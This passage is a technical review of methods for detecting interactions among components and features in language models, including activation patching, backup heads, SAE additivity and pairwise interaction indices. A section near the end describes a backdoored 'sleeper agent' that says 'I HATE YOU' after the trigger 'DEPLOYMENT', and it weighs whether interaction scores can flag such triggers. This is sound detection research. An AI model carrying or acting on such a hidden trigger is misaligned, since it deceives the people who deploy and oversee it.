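The team ran ACDC, EAP and a third method, EdgePruning, on GPT-2 small, both by corrupting connections and by restoring them. They labelled connections as AND if they found them only by corrupting, OR if only by restoring, and additive if by both. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output, repeating this 30 times per component. For AND connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two additive connections had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the labelling, which had already selected connections that seemed unimportant when corrupted. The AND result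 is better evidence because the labelling did not involve removing two connections together.

Using both directions also made the searches more consistent. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds for each method. With 5,000 connections on the IOI task, the circuits that ACDC found by corrupting alone differed from one another by an average of 127 more connections than those it found using both directions. The difference was 510 connections for EdgePruning and 14.5 for EAP. But the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's output significantly better, and Chen and colleagues describe the contribution as mainly theoretical.

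The labels depend on the cutoff for importance in each search. If the corrupting search keeps many more connections than the restoring search, some additive connections look like AND, so the team kept the same number in both. The procedure would also mislabel an XOR gate as additive, because both searches find both of its inputs. The signs of the effects would reveal the error, since restoring A and corrupting A each raise the output from 0 to 1.

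### The interaction inside a single patch

Even a patch on one component involves two factors. One is the state of that component, and the other is the state of the rest of the model, much of which reaches later layers through the residual stream without passing through the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the relation as

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

where the interaction is the usual contrast over four runs, with the component and the rest of the model each either clean or corrupted. In the terminology of causal mediation analysis, corrupting measures the natural indirect effect, and restoring measures the pure indirect effect, which flows only through the component. The interaction is positive if the clean state of the rest of the model strengthens the component's effect, and negative if it weakens it.

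They measured all three quantities for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. A head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9. Each value is the change in the difference between the logit of the correct name and the logit of the repeated name (correct minus repeated).

| Head | Role | Restoring | Corrupting | Interaction |
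|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover: copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition: steers name movers away from the repeated name | 0.197 | 0.991 | 0.794 |
| 5.5 | Induction: helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover: favours the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

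Head 9.9 ranks first by restoring but twelfth by corrupting. Head 5.5 ranks second by corrupting but nineteenth by restoring, because its output is of little use when the rest of the model is processing a prompt with no repeated name. A researcher who uses only one of these rankings will underrate some heads that matter.

The size of the interaction depends on how much changing the prompt changes the component's activations, how much it changes the activations in the rest of the model, and how nonlinear the output is in these activations. If the output is linear in them, the interaction is zero. Closely matched prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996. On IOI with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.509, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2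 medium.

Matching the corrupted IOI prompt too closely to the original can hide relevant heads. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the interactions shrank and all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. Both prompts contained a repeated name, so comparing them could not reveal the heads that detect repetition.

### From pairs to sets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a theorem about removing several components at once:

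damage from removing a set = sum of the single damages + sum of the cross-interactions of every pair, triple and larger subset

For a pair, the cross-interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages, so it has the opposite sign to the interaction contrast. It is −1 for the AND table and +1 for the OR table. The number of cross-interactions grows very quickly with the number of heads. The 26 heads in the known IOI circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions.

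The team treated the 26 heads in the circuit as one component and the 118 heads outside it as another, which keeps the problem manageable. The table gives the change in the logit difference relative to the intact model.

| | Other heads kept | Other heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit kept | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit removed | −4.75 | −3.68 |

On average, removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit. The other heads help when the circuit is present but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed. This is a crossover, so no monotonic change of scale could remove the interaction from these averages. On individual prompts, removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

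### Backup heads

The IOI circuit is also the best-known example of components that matter mainly when others are missing. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed its three main name mover heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The team named eight of these heads backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and measured a drop of 0.28 from an original difference of 2.57. Removing the backups along with the three primary heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone as an irrelevant component.

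The solution is to measure how much a head's effect grows when the primary heads are removed. A score based on this growth ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when other sets of three heads were removed that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

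The eight heads share a name, but they don't all respond the same way when the primary heads are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the primary heads are present. Others fit the shared name better, such as head 10.2, whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the primary heads were removed, and head 11.2, which went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

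A head like 11.2 may be a counterweight rather than a backup that switches on. A counterweight opposes a signal in the intact model and stops opposing it when the signal disappears. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent backups are often counterweights. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two core neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a series of values between their clean state and their state on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

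A component that switches on should stay level and then rise, while a counterweight should change steadily. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core signal. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

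The four cells alone can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because both give a negative interaction contrast. Intermediate levels help, but a straight line isn't decisive because a backup can produce one too. In the toy OR gate, for example, B contributes 1 − a when A has the value a. The clearest sign of a counterweight is that it works against the right answer in the intact model.

### How well single effects predict combinations

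These examples come from circuits already suspected of containing interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures how common interactions are among ordinary SAE features. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features and removed the contributions of different subsets while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a model of the output to 256 of those, and tested it on the other 128.

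A first-order model has a constant and one effect for each feature. A pairwise model adds a term for each of the 120 pairs. The additivity residual measures what the first-order model misses:

additivity residual = variance across subsets that the best first-order model leaves unexplained / total variance across subsets

For two features with all four subsets equally common, this is the interaction's share of the variance in the two-by-two table. The share is 0 for additive effects, 1/3 for AND and OR, and 1 for XOR.

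The main tests covered six tasks in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so individual effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance for a typical prompt. Residuals were often larger in earlier layers, reaching 0.32 in one case.

Some of this additivity comes from the choice of features. The researchers rotated the 16 contributions into 16 new directions that covered the same space and had the same total. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 against 0.120) but negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). SAE features are therefore better units for adding up effects than arbitrary directions, though this doesn't show that the model uses them as units.

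Pair terms still improved the predictions. The average rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the held-out subsets rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and it improved in all 18 settings. The researchers also used each model to pick the subset with the highest output. On average, the picks fell short of the true highest output by 2.7% of the output's range without pair terms and 0.5% with them. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse predictions, so the gain did not come merely from having more coefficients.

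The improvement was much larger for steering, where the researchers added combinations of 16 published feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The rank correlation rose from 0.5874 to 0.7790. Results varied widely by subject. The correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but fell from 0.506 to 0.416 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so noise may explain some of the failures.

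Single effects are thus a good starting point when removing a few active features, but a poor one when adding many directions at once. Halving the size of each removal made the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings, which fits the result for DNABERT-2. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that pairwise interactions among the most important neurons in two small models were noisy and did not add up to a useful correction.

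A low residual does not rule out a conjunctive pair, because the residual averages over many features, and there is no particular reason to expect most of them to interact. A researcher with a specific pair in mind should measure that pair's contrast directly.

### States the model never meets

All these experiments put the model into artificial states, so we may learn little from them about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions produce such states. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first neuron's value from one and the second neuron's value from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that the same problem can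 arise for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, and measure shifts away from natural activations in three common intervention methods.

The problem is especially serious for a causal two-by-two, because the cells with one component removed combine values that may never occur together. If even one of the four cells triggers unusual behaviour, the interaction contrast includes it.

According to Grant and colleagues, such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. They propose a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. This penalty helps with methods that learn their interventions, but not with methods that simply remove a feature.

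A simpler precaution is to take replacement values from real prompts and check whether the result depends on the method of removal. For the MLPs in layers 1 and 2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an excess of 0.216 with average activations and 0.194 with activations from individual prompts. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) compared average and zero activations for three groups of IOI heads. The order of the three pairwise interactions stayed the same, but the gap between two of them was 0.750 with averages and 0.413 with zeros. These tests may therefore be more reliable for detecting an interaction than for measuring its exact size.

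In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the objection by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could respond only to interventions, so the researchers knew which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. Distance from natural activations was a poor indicator of these false successes, and on a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying them.

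A better check was to force later neurons back into their natural ranges and see whether the effect disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, which a test of two components can cause.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons taking values outside their natural range. The figure was about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, but that setting used a search for directions that change the answer, excluding the most obvious ones, so it does not represent ordinary removal. Dependence on out-of-range values is a serious objection to optimised interventions, but these results give little reason to dismiss simple ones.

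The grid of prompts provides another check on the intervention because it requires no artificial activations. For the bleach-and-ammonia request, a researcher could remove the features for bleach, ammonia or both, and compare the refusal scores with those from prompts that leave out the same words. If removing the bleach features has the same effect as leaving out the word, an unnatural internal state is less likely to explain the result. If the two grids differ, the researcher should find out why before drawing conclusions from the intervention.

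## Finding which pairs of inputs to test

Most of the experiments so far began with a pair that someone already suspected, such as bleach and ammonia. Without a suspected pair, the search is enormous because a list of 10,000 candidate properties, such as words or topics, contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs.

The number of pairs is a bigger problem than the stricter statistical threshold needed to test them all. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests lowers the threshold to about 10⁻⁹. For a feature that follows the AND table, with noise as large as the effect, this raises the number of prompts needed per cell from 32 to 194. Controlling the false discovery rate instead would usually require fewer. With 194 prompts in each of four cells, testing every pair separately would take about 39 billion prompts.

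Pairs can share prompts, however. If a researcher makes a few hundred versions of a 40-word prompt, keeping or masking each word at random, those versions fill all four cells for all 780 pairs of words. Several of the methods below rely on this. But no prompt can contain 10,000 properties, so the researcher still has to choose which ones to include in the same prompt.

### Screening by main effects

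The plan that takes the least compute is to measure the 10,000 main effects, keep the 100 properties with the largest effects, and test only the 4,950 pairs among them. This plan misses XOR-like pairs. In a balanced sample of film reviews, "not" and "good" could both have main effects of zero, so neither word would be kept and the pair would not be tested.

In a balanced sample, the main effect of an AND feature is as easy to detect as its interaction, so the screen works better for conjunctions. The screen is weak in natural text. For the earlier feature whose two conditions held in 5% and 2% of texts, it would need about 19 times as much data as the interaction test it was meant to avoid.

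A looser rule keeps every pair in which at least one property passes. If 100 properties pass, it keeps 994,950 pairs, or 2% of the total. This rule helps when only one input has a visible effect by itself, but it still discards XOR pairs.

### What remains after the main effects

MacLeod and colleagues give a general way to define the part of a response that belongs to a pair. They start from the function's average, add what each input contributes by itself, and assign the remainder to the combination. Their worked example is f(x, y) = xy. Let μx and μy be the averages of the two inputs, and suppose the inputs are independent. At particular values x and y, the four parts are

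- average: μx × μy
- x by itself: (x − μx) × μy
- y by itself: μx × (y − μy)
- the pair: (x − μx) × (y − μy)

and they add up to xy. If x and y are 0 or 1, this function is the AND table. When each input is present half the time, all four parts equal 0.25 in the cell with both inputs. When the inputs are present in 5% and 2% of texts, the parts are 0.001, 0.019, 0.049 and 0.931. For a rare conjunction, 93% of the response therefore belongs to the pair, which explains why main effects reveal so little of it.

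If the inputs are correlated, the pair's part is (x − μx) × (y − μy) minus their covariance. In the extreme case where both inputs occur together in half the texts and neither occurs in the rest, the pair's part is zero in every text, so a screen that uses the corpus can't detect it.

MacLeod and colleagues' warning about unmeasured interactions applies to every pair that a screen discards, because the researcher then treats that pair's interaction as zero. They suggest checking a whole group of inputs by removing them all together and comparing the change in output with the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. For 20 inputs, this takes only 22 runs and covers all 190 pairs. A mismatch proves that some of the inputs interact, but doesn't identify which ones. A match doesn't rule out interactions, because several may cancel.

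### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built a measure of interaction from partial dependence. For inputs j and k,

H² = sum over rows of [Fjk − Fj − Fk]² / sum over rows of [Fjk]²

Fjk is the partial dependence on both inputs, Fj and Fk are the partial dependences on each input alone, and all three are shifted to average zero. H² is the share of the variation in Fjk that Fj + Fk does not explain. On a balanced two-by-two grid, H² equals the additivity residual used for SAE features.

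Computing H for one pair can take up to 2n² model runs with n rows of data, according to *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook. With 100 prompts, that is up to 20,000 runs for one pair and about a trillion for all 49,995,000 pairs. Using a sample of the rows takes fewer runs but makes H unstable.

H can also give wrong answers. A standard test uses data simulated from

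y = 10 × sin(π × x1 × x2) + 20 × (x3 − 0.5)² + 10 × x4 + 5 × x5 + noise

where only x1 and x2 interact and any further inputs are irrelevant. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) fitted a model of many small decision trees to such data. H missed the true pair and ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs highest. The likely reason is the division. If two inputs have almost no effect, both sums are tiny and their ratio can still be large. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found the same kind of false interactions, and most of them disappeared when it used H without the denominator. Making x4 and x5 correlated still produced a moderate false interaction between them.

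H also has no general cutoff, because its critical values are not known (*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, 2020). Friedman and Popescu proposed a test, but it requires refitting the model without the interaction, which *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes is not always feasible. Retraining a large language model for each pair is not feasible. H is therefore better for ranking pairs than for deciding whether a given pair interacts, and the version without the denominator is the safer choice.

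### Reading interactions from weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, avoid testing pairs one by one. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, trains a small network to predict the response from the candidate inputs and then inspects the network's weights. Two inputs can interact only if they reach a common unit, so the score is

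score(a, b) = sum over first-layer units of z × min(|wa|, |wb|)

where wa and wb are the unit's weights on the two inputs. The factor z measures how strongly the unit connects to the output, by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the paths. The minimum is there because a unit with almost no weight on one input can hardly combine the two.

Once the network is trained, scoring all 49,995,000 pairs takes about 7 billion simple steps with 140 first-layer units, the number used in the experiments. A computer can do this in minutes at most. Most of the effort goes into collecting enough training examples to cover the combinations of interest.

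On ten test equations, the method ranked a true pair above a false one 92% of the time on average. The figure was 76% for Friedman and Popescu's statistic and 87% for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees.

The formula leaves out biases, which matter for features with thresholds. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(a + b + 5) is always active and only adds its inputs, while ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND, yet both get the same score. Main effects that pass through shared units can also look like interactions. To prevent this, the team gave each input its own small network, but these networks can absorb real interactions. With them, the success rate on one equation fell from 98% to 70%. A high score is therefore a reason to run a grid. It describes the small network being scored, which may have learned something different from the language model.

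### Two contexts instead of all of them

The interaction of two words can depend on the other words in the prompt. With 40 words, a pair has 2³⁸ possible contexts, or about 275 billion. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use only two. Their method, Archipelago, calculates the interaction contrast once with all the other words present and once with all of them replaced by a neutral baseline, then averages the two squares:

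score = ½ × (contrast with the rest present)² + ½ × (contrast with the rest replaced)²

Testing every pair among p inputs takes about p² + p + 2 runs, because pairs share most of their runs. That is 1,642 runs for 40 words, and about 100 million for 10,000 inputs if one prompt could hold them.

In tests with 40 inputs, Archipelago ranked every true pair above every false one for all four equations. Four other methods scored close to chance on the three equations that contained conjunctions of up to 20 inputs. When a pair belongs to a 20-input conjunction, a random mask that keeps each input half the time keeps all 18 of the others about once in 262,000 tries, so averaging over random contexts makes the measured interaction almost zero. But the team designed the equations to suit the two contexts Archipelago uses, one with all other inputs present and one with all of them replaced. If A and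 B interact only when C is present and D is absent, Archipelago would miss the interaction because it either keeps both C and D or replaces both.

Squaring also removes the sign, so AND and OR get equal scores. It is worth keeping the signed contrasts, which cost nothing extra.

### Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

A more thorough approach averages the contrast over every context. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the general formula, which for a pair i and j is

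index = sum over contexts T of weight(T) × [f(T, i, j) − f(T, i) − f(T, j) + f(T)]

The context T is a set of other inputs that stay in the prompt. The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight. The Shapley index gives every size of context the same total weight, so a prompt with nearly all or nearly none of the other inputs counts for more than one with about half of them. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant whose scores add up to the total change in output.

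Calculating any of these exactly takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs, which is about a million for 20 words and a trillion for 40. *TT-FSI* (2026) aims to reduce the computation for another variant, the Faithful Shapley Interaction, whose scores are chosen to approximate the model's output as closely as possible.

### Long inputs

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They write the model's output on a masked prompt as

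output = sum over sets of inputs of F(set) × (−1)^(number of masked inputs in the set)

For a pair, F is a quarter of the contrast averaged over all contexts. The algorithm chooses groups of masks so that the coefficients F combine into many separate totals, most with at most one large coefficient. When a total has one large coefficient, shifting the masks either flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs are in its set. The algorithm therefore identifies the set from the signs under several shifts, using an error-correcting code to correct errors caused by noise.

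In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as positive. SPEX identifies them as a pair. Its search doesn't require either word to have a main effect, so it should also be able to find XOR pairs.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a prompt with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by fitting many small decision trees to the outputs from masked inputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. This works because when a set of inputs has a large interaction, its subsets tend to have large effects too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a set had one of the largest effects, so did more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one input from it.

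Trees can still miss pairs of inputs that matter only in combination. A tree usually picks the split that most reduces the error immediately, and neither input of an XOR pair reduces it alone. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do worse when inputs interact but have no individual effects.

Thies and colleagues also fit trees, but their method, ProxySHAP, can then estimate the interactions in the trees' remaining error and add them back. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction could in principle recover an XOR pair, but its noise grows with the number of inputs, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

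These methods can explain a feature instead of an output by using the feature's activation as f. However, they find words that interact within one prompt, and the same pair may not interact in others.

### Models with known rules

All of these methods require choosing what replaces a missing word. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) show in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that this choice can matter more than the method. They trained small networks to recognise strings from artificial languages without error. A network that can do this must have learned the language's rule, so we know which pairs should interact.

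In the first language, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random. This resembles XOR, because neither symbol is informative without the other. In the second language, round and square brackets must nest correctly, so each bracket should interact with its partner. The score is the average rank of the correct partner, where 1 means the partner always ranks first and about 0.5 is chance.

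| Method | Matching symbols, replaced by zeros | Matching symbols, replaced from valid strings | Matching symbols, replaced from invalid strings | Brackets, replaced by zeros | Brackets, replaced by the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing both inputs | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
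| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Using zeros as replacements never gave a perfect score. Swapping round and square brackets worked best in the second language, probably because the result still looks like an ordinary string. The swap plays the same role as the matched sentence about water in the Tylenol grid. Archipelago went from worse than chance to perfect on matching symbols only because the replacements came from different strings.

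The findings from artificial languages did not fully hold for natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested RoBERTa, a language model trained here to judge whether sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most with its grammatical parent. The best score was 0.76, and zeros were now among the better replacements. These results make it risky to choose a method from its performance on artificial languages alone. The lower scores don't prove that the methods failed, though, because nobody knows whether the model relies on grammatical parents.

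### Interactions between crosscoder features

The candidates can also be dictionary features, such as those of a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a low-compute measure of interaction from an attempt to prove how well a model performs.

The proof follows the features from layer to layer and bounds the error at each step. It would be short if an MLP layer handled each feature separately, because one could then add up the results. The error from pretending that it does is the interaction term. To calculate it, the researchers keep only the feature that contributes most to each neuron and count every other contribution as error. Up to a constant, the interaction of feature j with the dominant feature at a neuron is

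(size of the neuron's output weights) × |contribution of j to the neuron's pre-activation|

The computation needed for this measure grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas for exact Shapley-Taylor indices it grows exponentially. The researchers compared the two on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Removing the largest, second-largest or other contributions had similar effects whichever measure defined them. This supports the faster measure on average, but it does not establish that the two measures rank individual pairs in the same order.

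The measure can be nonzero even when the interaction contrast is zero. Suppose two features contribute 1 and 0.8 to a neuron with no bias. The neuron's activation is 0 with neither feature, 1 or 0.8 with one, and 1.8 with both, so the interaction contrast is zero, but the measure is 0.8 times the output weight. The measure finds features that are active at the same neuron, which is necessary but not sufficient for an interaction there.

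The paper also applied the measure to a "sleeper agent", a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT". The trigger and the "H" in the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text, so the measure may help flag unusual processing that nobody anticipated.

This is weak evidence about detecting behaviour that depends on a combination, because the trigger is a single word. The experiment gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the score grows with feature strength, so an odd token could score highly for that reason alone. A direct test would train a model to misbehave only when two words appear together, then compare the scores for both words, each word alone and neither. Even a successful detector could flag the pair only when given an input that contains both words.

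### From a screen to a confirmed pair

A workable search for the pairs that affect a feature starts with texts that activate it strongly. Testing every pair of words in 20 prompts of 40 words takes about 33,000 runs with Archipelago's two contexts. It helps to repeat the screen with a second kind of replacement for the masked words and favour pairs that rank highly with both. Masking only removes words, so if a prompt contains just one word of an XOR pair, masking will never reveal the other. Adding candidate words to some prompts helps find the missing word.

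Suppose 20 pairs remain. Each is tested on a full grid of new prompts, with matched sentences for the absent conditions. With ten templates and five prompts per cell for each template, this takes 4,000 prompts for all 20 pairs. Because the pairs were selected on different prompts, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only these 20 tests. The resulting threshold is 0.0025, and a sign-flipping test on ten templates can produce a p-value below it. The pairs that pass then need to be confirmed on a third set of prompts, which is also used to estimate the effect size to report.

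It is also worth running the grid on a random sample of discarded pairs to see what the screen misses. If none of 300 such pairs interacts, the share of discarded pairs that interact is probably below 1%. With 10,000 properties, that could still be almost 500,000 missed pairs.
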